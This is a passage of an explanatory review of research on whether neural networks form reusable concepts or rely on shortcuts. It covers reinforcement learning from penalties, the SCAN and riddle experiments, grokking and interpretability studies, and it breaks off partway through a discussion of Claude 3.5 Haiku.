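# Whether neural networks form general concepts and learn from feedback not to repeat harm

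## What concepts, weights and feedback mean in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are tuned during training through examples or trial and error. These networks recognise photographs, play games, write text and, as agents, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Researchers disagree about whether they form general concepts or only detect patterns tied to their training data, and about whether a bad outcome teaches them to avoid similar outcomes from then on. A toddler who touches a hot stove once does both when she afterwards keeps away from the stove and also from the kettle, the iron and the oven door. She needs a concept of hot things that covers objects that look nothing like a stove, and she needs to remember the lesson after the pain has gone.

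### Concepts and shortcuts

Philosophers do not agree on what a concept is. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, avoids that dispute by asking what a concept enables someone to do. Someone who has a concept can distinguish the cases it applies to from those it doesn't, and can perform certain tasks. A child has the concept of addition if she can solve moderately hard sums she has never seen before, and she can have it partly, for instance if she can add positive numbers but not negative ones.

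Shani (2026), in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, extends this approach by listing thirteen operations that concepts support, using the zebra as a running example. Someone who has the concept can recognise an unfamiliar subspecies, form new combinations such as a zebra tea party, infer that a particular zebra eats plants without seeing it eat, and revise the concept's boundary after learning that the okapi is not a zebra despite its stripes. Shani does not present the list as complete.

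For a neural network, a concept is an internal representation of a property or relation that the network can apply to cases that differ on the surface from those it learned on. It should also combine with other concepts and serve more than one task. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, discusses a network that learned to label scenes and developed units that respond to aeroplanes, though nobody had given it that category. It did so because aeroplanes help to identify both airfields and hangars. Räz also warns that such a unit may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees a plane. Transfer learning, a routine practice in which developers adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data, is better evidence of reuse. Freiesleben argues that this would fail if the first round of training had taught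 the network only the quirks of its own dataset.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) give the standard example in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, where they showed photographs of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and not cow. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, attribute failures like this to the training photographs, since detecting grass is a successful way to label cows if most of the cows stand on grass.

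The beach photograph tests out-of-distribution generalisation, which means good performance on cases that differ systematically from the training data. Beery and colleagues measured it with pictures from camera traps, the fixed cameras that biologists leave in the field to photograph passing animals. They trained a network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on new pictures from those locations and from nine others in the same region with the same kinds of animal. The network misclassified 19% of the animals at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the errors to 8% and 20%, so the scenery had caused many of the errors, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations. Even with whole pictures, the network classified about six in ten animals correctly at the new locations, so some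 of what it had learned applied there too.

Mixed results of this sort are why "pattern" and "concept" work better as the two ends of a scale than as two boxes. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, puts a lookup table at one end, which stores every training example and nothing more, and at the other a compact model that gives good predictions across a wide range of conditions. The measure is compression. Write L(D) for the length of a plain listing of the data, L(H) for the length of a hypothesis about them, and L(D | H) for the length of whatever still needs spelling out once the hypothesis is in hand. The hypothesis has captured a regularity only if

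L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

A shortcut is hard to spot because, unlike a lookup table, it compresses the data. The rule "cows stand on grass" is short and fits many photographs, but it describes a regularity in the photographs rather than in cows. According to Freeborn, most real systems lie somewhere between a lookup table and a unified concept. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, add that a single language model can contain memorised strings, rough statistical rules and unified concepts at once. It therefore makes more sense to ask which mechanism produced a given answer than where the whole model belongs on the scale.

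A network's correct answers usually don't show which rule it learned. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and testing on similar pictures cannot show which one the network uses.

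*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. One network came from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other to copy the picture, which it did almost perfectly. They then changed single weights in each network. In the bred network, such a change might open the mouth while keeping the face symmetrical. In the copy, the same kind of change distorted the skull in meaningless ways. The bred network encodes the skull's symmetry once and uses it for both sides, whereas the copy holds scattered pieces that happen to produce a symmetrical picture.

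Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem, but their evidence for this is much weaker. It comes from a few trials on GPT-3, a long-superseded model from 2020, which added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. Kumar and colleagues also accept that such errors become less common as models grow, whether or not the models' internal structure improves.

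Researchers can also look for concepts inside a network. Freiesleben says that part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept applies, and if removing or altering it changes what the network can do with the concept. Beckmann and Queloz describe a case that comes close to meeting both conditions. A pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it. When researchers forced this pattern far above its normal range, the model described itself as the bridge.

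### How a network learns

Most training starts from prediction error. The network produces an output, a formula called the loss function scores how wrong it was, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. For a single weight w the step is

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is now the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as w rises, and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over a very large number of examples. Nothing in the rule favours cows over grass. Any change that lowers the error will do.

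Reinforcement learning replaces the right answer with consequences. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the basic loop: an agent observes its situation and acts, and the environment responds with a new situation. A reward, which is just a number, scores each action. The agent's policy is the rule, here computed by a network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of rewards. A penalty is a negative reward that makes an action less likely. It is the nearest machine counterpart of what animal psychologists call punishment. (The phrase "negative reinforcement" sounds as if it meant the same thing, but psychologists use it for the strengthening of a behaviour that removes something unpleasant.)

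One widely used method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of how well each action will turn out. After every action it applies this update, given here as in *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025), a study of heating and cooling control:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

- s is the current situation, or state, and a is the action the agent takes in it.
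- Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the total future reward from taking a in s.
- r is the reward that follows, so a penalty is a negative r.
- s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among all the actions a′ available there.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count.
- α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

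Suppose a robot starts with an estimate of 0 for touching a stove, loses 10 points when it gets burned, and the episode ends there. With α at 0.1, the first burn lowers the estimate to −1, the second to −1.9 and the third to −2.71. With α at 1, the first burn lowers it to −10. In either case, if the robot always picked the action with the highest estimate and had a harmless alternative at 0, it would stop touching the stove after one burn. But such learners also need to act at random some of the time, or they would never find out what untried actions do. In the heating study, the share of random actions starts at 100% and never falls below 1%, so the learner still occasionally tries actions with low estimates during training.

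How much a delayed penalty counts also depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, a penalty that arrives fifteen steps after the act that caused it counts for 86% of its size, and at 0 it counts for nothing.

In its simplest form, Q-learning stores its estimates in a table, with one entry for each pair of state and action. The burn then changes the entry for this stove but not the one for the kettle. If a network computes the estimates instead, the same weights serve every pair, so a correction about the stove will generally shift the estimate for the kettle too. Whether it shifts the right way depends on what the network represents. If the network represents something like "hot things", the agent may avoid the kettle after a single burn on the stove. If it represents dark boxes with knobs instead, the agent may start avoiding the radio and keep touching the kettle.

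### Where a lesson can be kept

A lesson can sit in the weights, in the context or in external memory, and these last for very different lengths of time.

Developers of large language models normally fix the weights at release, so nothing that happens in use changes what that version learned in training. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, gives the example of a user telling a chatbot that it did a good job, which does not change the weights. A developer can train the model further and release a new version, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites weights that held something the model learned earlier. A few research designs keep learning while they run. Google's Titans, for example, adds a small module that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model's weights stay fixed.

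The context is the text a language model can read while it works. The largest contexts hold one or two million tokens (words or pieces of words). A correction typed there can change the model's behaviour in its next reply, without any training. But the correction disappears when the session ends, or earlier if the text grows so long that the beginning drops out.

External memory consists of stored records or notes that an agent can retrieve and place in its context in later tasks. A note lasts until someone deletes it, so a successor to the model that wrote it can also use it. Transformer compares the arrangement to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. A note affects what the model does only if the system retrieves it at the right moment and the model acts on it.

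*SCALE* (Su, 2026) describes a system meant to move lessons from records into a neural network's weights. A small network makes the routine decisions. When it makes a mistake, or when enough related cases have accumulated, the system calls a large language model, which reviews past experiences and proposes a concept that might explain them. The small network trains on the concept only after the concept passes an independent check. In simulated tasks, this raised accuracy on difficult cases from 55% to 66%, and the small network could then use the concept without calling the language model again.

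### Three meanings of learning from a harm

When people say a system learned from a harm, they may mean any of three things, and a system can do one without doing the others.

**Non-repetition** means not repeating the same act in the same situation. The robot with a table of estimates can achieve this after one burn, without a concept of heat.

**Transfer** means avoiding similar harms elsewhere, which does require a concept. In Su's example, an agent is harmed by sharp glass and by stone fragments, and forms the concept of sharp edges in contact with the body. A later encounter with something sharp but flexible shows that rigidity isn't part of the concept. Smooth edges and protected contact serve as counterexamples that keep the concept from applying to everything. However, the language model that proposes the concept was trained on text about sharp things before the agent encountered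 any, so Su's results don't show a network forming such a concept from harm alone.

**Retention** means that the system still avoids the harm much later, after other training or in a new session. A correction in the context can produce non-repetition and perhaps transfer, but be gone the next day. A lesson stored in fixed weights will last, but it may cover only the cases it was learned from.

Transfer and retention may still be connected, at least where training continues. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) studied small networks that compute y = |x|, a V-shaped curve with two mirror-image arms. They built some by hand to store the symmetry once and trained others on points from the curve. They then retrained all of them on the right arm only, through twenty cycles of lowering its slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it back. The hand-built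 networks retained the left arm far better than the trained ones. Image-drawing networks from Picbreeder, including the skull, showed the same advantage over trained copies.

The hand-built networks fully resisted forgetting only when the slope changed in small steps, and they had no advantage when the new target was a saw-tooth wave that broke the symmetry. Lehman and Stanley had to build or borrow their well-organised networks because no general method for training them exists yet. However, adding a training objective that copied a well-organised network's internal structure did reduce forgetting in ordinary networks.

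## The view that networks match patterns without abstracting

Some researchers hold that ordinary training teaches a network only which things tend to occur together. Such a network can still answer many new questions correctly, because most new questions resemble old ones, but it fails when the resemblance is misleading. Critics argued this decades before anyone built a large language model. If they are right, it would not be surprising that developers lack a general method for training well-organised networks.

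### The argument from systematicity

Anyone who can understand the sentence "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, called this property systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. They contrasted it with memorising a phrase book, since "you can learn any part of a phrase book without learning the rest". Someone who learned English that way might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

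Native speakers are never like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that sentences have reusable parts. If "John" and "Mary" are both noun phrases, and "loves" can join any two noun phrases, one rule produces both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". They argued that the same holds for thought. Someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, so the mind must build the two thoughts from the same parts.

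The networks of the 1980s seemed to have no such parts. A link between two units meant only that activity in one affected activity in the other. Suppose a network represents the belief that John loves Mary by activating three units: "John acts", "loves" and "Mary is acted on". To add the belief that Bill hates Sally, it activates three more. But the same six units would be active if John loved Sally and Bill hated Mary, because nothing records which units belong to the same belief. A designer could add a unit for every full combination, such as "John loves Mary", but would then need about as many units as the language has sentences.

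The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar case in terms of variables, which are placeholders that a rule can fill with anything of the right kind. The rule "to do x twice, do x and then do x again" works as well for a verb someone has just learned as for one they have used all their life. Marcus calls a mind that works with such rules an "algebraic mind".

In 2021, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, gave this view of language models its best-known slogan. A stochastic parrot strings words together according to how they combined in its training text, without reference to what they mean. This objection differs from Fodor and Pylyshyn's, because a system could have perfectly reusable parts and still connect its words to nothing outside text.

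Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks don't explain why every human mind is systematic. They allowed that a network could behave systematically by implementing a symbol system, much as a computer's circuits run a program. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), who defend the argument in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate it with a language of four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker who had memorized all four could use the language perfectly, but the memorized list wouldn't explain why no speaker ever knows only three. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that Paul Smolensky, one of the argument's chief opponents, accepted that systematicity follows automatically in a symbol system but takes considerable ingenuity to achieve in a network.

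Whether a network can apply what it has learned to a new case matters more here than whether it explains the human mind. A robot that avoids both the stove and the kettle has done what its owner wanted, whatever its internal structure. Researchers can test such behaviour directly.

### Commands with an unfamiliar verb

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands built from a vocabulary of 13 words. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions, so that "run twice" becomes RUN RUN and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the standard design for translation.

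When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of the commands and tested them on the rest, the best network got 99.8% right. They then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, repeated many times, and on the other verbs in every kind of combination, including "run twice" and "walk opposite left". They tested these networks on combinations with "jump", such as "jump twice". The best of 180 network variants got 1.2% of these commands right, and the variant that had done best across all the experiments got 0.08%.

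The networks scored much higher, 90.3%, on the same test with "turn left". They had never seen "turn left" in a combination either, but they had seen the action it stands for, because commands such as "walk left" also begin with a left turn. Still, one network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person who understood both phrases making that mistake.

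To test whether the networks had simply lacked evidence that "jump" was the same sort of word as "walk", Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. With eight of them, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. So the networks could generalise, but they did so gradually as they saw more examples, whereas a learner with the rule for "twice" would have needed no examples of "jump twice".

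Lake and Baroni found a similar result in a small translation experiment. They added the sentence "I am daxy", with its French translation, to a network's training data 1,000 times. The network then translated only one of eight new "daxy" sentences correctly, getting "he is daxy" right but others such as "you are daxy" wrong. It correctly translated all eight corresponding sentences with "tired", a word it had seen in 80 different constructions.

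*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that the SCAN test does not necessarily measure strong generalisation. A different kind of network did better on the test, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), its errors were unsystematic, so it had not fully mastered any of the rules.

### What practice in recombining words changed

Lake and Baroni later got the opposite result by changing how they trained the network. In their 2023 paper, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, they trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on small puzzles. Each puzzle contained several commands with their answers, and the network had to answer a new command that combined the same words differently. The meanings of the words changed from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising what "jump" meant didn't help. The network did well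 only if it worked out the meanings from the examples in each puzzle. Lake and Baroni call this meta-learning because the network practises learning. Its weights stayed fixed during testing, so it could learn new words only from the examples in its context.

On the "jump" test, the error rate fell to 0.22%. A transformer of the same design with ordinary training had an error rate of 99.27%, so the improvement did not come from the newer type of network.

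Lake and Baroni also compared a network with 25 people on a task in which nonsense words stood for coloured circles and for operations on them. If "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. People gave the exact answer in 80.7% of cases and the network in 82.4%. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating each word into exactly one circle.

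But even with practice, the network got every answer wrong on SCAN commands that needed longer sequences of actions than any in training. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method works on new puzzles of a kind the network has practised, and that meta-learning alone won't make a standard network generalise to other kinds.

Goodale and Mascarenhas found tighter limits than this suggests. They gave the coloured-circle network 100 randomly generated commands in the same language Lake and Baroni had tested, and tried each one with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of the commands and always wrong on 25. On one command, it was right 62% of the time when the newly introduced colour was green and 16% when it was yellow, although a network that had learned the rule would do equally well with either.

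Their clearest test concerned repetition. During training, the network had met rules that produced between two and eight circles. It could learn a new word that meant "repeat this three times" but not one that meant "repeat this nine times" or "repeat this once", although the last only requires leaving the circle as it is. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without any rules of length four, it could not reliably handle four repetitions, even though it had practised three and five. They did not give these tests to people, but they expect people would pass easily. Someone who understood "three times" and "five times" would almost certainly understand "four times".

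So the failure on "jump" came from the training rather than from a fixed limit on what networks can do. But the skill that better training produced worked within the practised range and often failed beyond it. This falls short of Marcus's algebraic mind, which could apply the rule to any number.

Large language models get much broader practice, since their training text combines words in an enormous variety of ways. GPT-4, a 2023 model, got 58% on the coloured-circle task in Lake and Baroni's tests. Researchers still disagree about how to describe the progress since 2017. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) maintains that networks still lack human-like systematicity. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) agrees that a gap remains but calls it "smaller than ever before", and points out that people don't follow rules perfectly either.

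### Shortcuts in images and facts that run one way

Vision research supplied the other main evidence for the pattern-matching view. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that was trained to find pneumonia in scans but learned to detect a metal token that one hospital placed on its images. It learned very little about pneumonia, but its predictions were reasonably good because it could tell where a scan came from, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

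Texture may be a more general shortcut. Researchers test for it with pictures that combine the shape of one kind of object with the surface of another, then check which of the two the network names. People mostly go by shape. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks went mostly by texture, but networks that also received guidance from language during training relied markedly more on shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the claim that standard networks have this bias. If the bias is real, the results with language guidance show that it depends on training, as the failure on "jump" did.

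Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that language models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. A model might learn from its training text who an actor's mother is, yet fail to name the actor when asked who the mother's child is. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, take this as a sign that models store associations rather than the logical relation between A and B.

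The fault occurs when a model has to recall a fact from its weights. If the sentence "A is B" is in the context, a model can usually work out the reverse. Developers can also state a fact in both directions in the training text, but the model may then have learned two associations, while a person would only need to learn one fact.

### Riddles with the trick removed

The SCAN experiments tested small networks on artificial commands. Fascendini and colleagues tested whether the same criticism applies to large language models that answer ordinary questions in English. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. Each result, which they call a "riddle riddle", looks like a riddle but has a plain answer.

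In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, and the reader has to explain how. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is one night after Sunday, so there is nothing to explain. Someone who only recognises the riddle, without reading the altered question, will still bring up the horse.

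The researchers put each of the 60 questions to nine models ten times, which gave 5,400 responses. They asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another language model graded the responses, and its grades agreed closely with a person's grades on 240 of them. The researchers also gave the questions to 100 adults at Princeton University, who each answered six, three of each kind.

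| | Correct on real riddles | Correct with the trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse when the riddles were altered to remove the trick, while people did much better. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick. People typically made the opposite mistake of taking a real riddle literally, but this accounted for only 57.6% of their errors on real riddles.

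These scores use a lenient marking scheme that accepts any answer that makes sense. For the altered cowboy riddle, it accepts the answer that the horse is called Sunday, since a horse of that name can leave on a Monday. The researchers therefore also recorded whether each response relied on a trick. The models relied on one in 82.7% of responses to real riddles and 49.7% of responses to altered ones, so the change in wording had some effect. For people, the figures were 63.3% and 11.6%.

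Fascendini and colleagues suspected that the models had memorised the original riddles, so they gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and the models that reproduced more riddles also tended to solve more of them. For each standard deviation increase in how closely a model reproduced a riddle, its odds of answering correctly rose by 43% on the original and fell by 24% on the altered version. This is strong evidence that the models often retrieved a known answer instead of working one out.

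A model can memorise riddles without usually looking for a trick in altered versions of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as any other model, yet it looked for a trick in only about 3% of its responses to the altered versions, while every other model did so in more than a third. General ability did not protect against this error, since Claude Haiku 4.5 did far better on the altered riddles than Claude Opus 4.6, although it is a smaller and cheaper model.

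The nine models also answered without extended reasoning, a mode in which a model writes out its working first, whereas people had no time limit. The results therefore describe a model's first response. A model that works through the dates before answering might notice that Monday follows Sunday, but the experiment didn't measure how often that would happen. The companies behind the strongest of these models have since released newer ones.

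Expecting a trick might be a sensible bet for a system that has seen many riddles, since nearly every text that sounds like a riddle has one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still failed to check whether the question needed a trick. The bet explains why the habit developed, but the answers are still wrong. The same habit would be a problem for a system that had to recognise a familiar danger in an unfamiliar form, or notice that something that looks dangerous is harmless.

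### What comes to mind for abstract words

The stochastic parrot argument concerns meaning, which riddles test only indirectly. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) looked at how language models treat abstract words, which have no object to point at. The word "art" might make a person think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Many psychologists believe such experiences are part of what the word means to people.

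The researchers took an earlier study of people and repeated it with 21 language models. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each noun. They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social life, and associations with other words. Then they compared the mix of categories for each noun with the mix in people's answers.

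The researchers used the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 if two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. No model got above 0.37, while they estimated that two groups of people would reach about 0.97 with each other. Compared with people, the models produced more word associations and fewer feelings. They also resembled each other much more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to the human pattern.

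The original participants responded to German words, while the models received English translations. But a second experiment, based on a different study with 236 abstract words, gave nearly the same result. The best models scored about 0.33, compared with 0.91 between groups of people.

The correlation of 0.37 measures how closely models and people agree on which words prompt which kinds of association, not what share of abstract concepts models understand. A model could list unusual associations for "justice" and still correctly judge whether a new case is unjust, which the experiment didn't test. The correlation also compares each model with the average of many people, and a single person would probably match that average less closely than another group would.

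The models did much better in a further experiment, where the researchers asked them directly to rate how strongly each of 751 nouns relates to 14 things, including colour, emotion and morality. The best model scored 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better than small ones. The models therefore had at least some of the information about feelings, although it seldom appeared in their free associations.

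Chlapanis and colleagues also found patterns of activity inside two small models from Google's Gemma family that tracked human ratings of emotion, social life and the senses. When they artificially strengthened these patterns in one of the models, that model gave more associations of the matching kind. Some of the patterns also responded to unrelated words, so they were at best rough versions of the human categories.

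## The view that networks form reusable concepts

Other researchers argue that learning to predict leads networks to form concepts, because concepts are an efficient way to predict. Someone who sells apples at 40 cents each could memorise a price list or learn to multiply by 40. The rule takes up less space and also works for quantities that aren't on the list. If training favours short solutions, a network that starts with something like a list should move towards a rule.

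Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues suggest in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) that abstractions emerge because they are "useful compressions" for making such predictions. On this view, learning only statistics does not rule out forming concepts, since a model may need concepts to get the statistics right.

But "cows stand on grass" is also a short solution, so the argument needs an account of when training will lead to the concept instead of the shortcut.

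### When the mathematics guarantees a concept

Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, give one set of conditions. In their example, a network has to classify handwritten digits both as odd or even and as small or large, which sorts the digits into four groups. They examine how the network's hidden layer, the units between input and output, represents these groups.

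Suppose that the layer has two units, and that their average activity is (0, 0) for small odd digits, (1, 0) for small even ones, (0, 1) for large odd ones and (1, 1) for large even ones. Going from odd to even then adds (1, 0) whether the digit is small or large. Wang and colleagues call this an abstract representation. If the layer instead has four units, one for each group, going from odd to even switches off the first unit and switches on the second for small digits, but switches off the third and switches on the fourth for large ones, so the two changes involve different units.

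The parallelism score measures this difference. If Δ_small is the change from odd to even among small digits, and Δ_large is the same change among large ones, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

PS = (Δ_small · Δ_large) / (|Δ_small| |Δ_large|)

It is 1 for the layer with two units and 0 for the layer with four. A simple classifier that reads either hidden layer can learn to tell odd from even perfectly if it trains on all four groups. If it trains only on small digits, it will still work on large ones with the two-unit layer. With the four-unit layer it will fail, because it will have learned to use only two units, which are inactive whenever the digit is large. The four-unit layer represents each group separately, so only the two-unit layer has a concept of evenness that carries over to new cases.

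Wang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer scores 1 whenever its weights achieve the best possible balance between small errors and small weights on the task. They extended the result to several types of unit and to deeper networks. The proof assumes that the network must output the properties themselves and that every combination of them is equally common in training. It also assumes that the inputs are either unrelated to each other or vary mainly in ways that matter to the task. The cow photographs violate at least one of these assumptions, since cows on beaches were much rarer than cows on grass.

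Training on several tasks at once matters because a shortcut that works for one task will often fail for another. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) proves a related guarantee for any optimal classifier that has more tasks than its input has dimensions. Laura Driscoll and colleagues found this kind of reuse in an experiment described in The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*. They trained one network on 15 tasks, such as remembering a signal or responding to it as fast as possible. Tasks that needed the same operation came to share a pattern of activity, so two tasks that required memory used the same memory mechanism. When the researchers deleted a cluster of units, performance fell only on the tasks that relied on it. A network with relevant earlier training reused its mechanisms on a new task, while one without such training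 performed poorly.

Developers can also build a network with separate modules for forming concepts and for using them to make judgements about images, as Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*. One such network can pass its concepts to another. This shows that networks can hold transferable concepts, but not that ordinary training produces them.

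The theorems also describe ideal networks, and real training may stop short of the ideal. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out what happens along the way in a simplified network that learns about the shape and colour of objects. Their measure of abstraction, α, is the same as the parallelism score. By the end of training it reaches

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

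Here ν_x describes the inputs and ν_y the answers the network has to give. Each is a ratio comparing how much depends on the particular combination of shape and colour with how much depends on shape alone. If either ratio is 0, abstraction is perfect. If both are 0.25, α is 0.6, and the network has only a partial concept of shape.

Networks usually seem to form only partial concepts. When Yang and colleagues trained an image network on pictures of coloured 3D shapes, α rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. In a separate network, a classifier that had learned shapes from red objects made fewer mistakes on blue ones as α increased. Under this theory, then, networks form concepts to varying degrees, and the degree predicts how well what they learn from some cases applies to others.

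### How a small network learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues tracked a network as it went from memorizing a list of answers to using a general rule. They trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 is 37, because the count starts again at 0 after 112. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

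The network soon got every training sum right but still did badly on sums it had never seen, so it had memorised its list. Its accuracy on the unseen sums stayed low for thousands of rounds of training, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 rounds. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart to find out how it added. It turns each number into an angle, as if the numbers were spaced around a circle. The number a gets the angle wa, where

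w = 2πk / 113

and k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle. To add a and b, it uses an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

This and the matching identity for the sine give the angle of the sum. The network then scores every possible answer c by computing cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. It needs no separate step to start again at 0, because a full turn around the circle returns to the same point.

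With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For instance, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 when k is 14, but −0.99 when k is 35. The network added up the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and only the right answer scores 1 on all five.

The researchers checked this account by interfering with the network. Its errors became much larger when they removed any one of the five circles from its output, and smaller when they removed everything except the five. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in one layer with trigonometric formulas without changing the network's accuracy.

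Once the researchers knew the method, they could look for it earlier in training. For the first 1,400 rounds, the network only memorised. Between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, the circular method gradually formed, but results on new sums hardly improved. Accuracy on new sums jumped only during the next 4,600 rounds, after the network lost the memorised answers.

The cause was weight decay, a common training technique that keeps pulling all the weights towards zero. The circular method gets the sums right with smaller weights than the memorised list needs, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks did not switch from the list to the circular method. With more training data, accuracy on old and new sums improved together, without a delay. This is an example of the compression argument that is small enough to check, and it shows that the outcome depends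 on both the data and the training method.

*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports that researchers soon found grokking in networks other than transformers, though on a limited number of classification tasks. Some researchers had suspected that it was peculiar to transformers. The rule that Nanda and colleagues found is also narrow. It covers every sum on one clock, but the network cannot accept a 114th number as input and would need more training to add on a clock with 100 hours. A child who understood clock addition could switch to the new clock after a short explanation.

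### Concepts inside large language models

Large models are much harder to analyze. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that as models grow, researchers' knowledge of how they work may fall further behind what they can do. But researchers can still study individual answers.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best-known examples. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, made of 30 million "features", which are patterns of activity that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.

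The researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The stand-in suggested that the model took these two steps and also used a shortcut.

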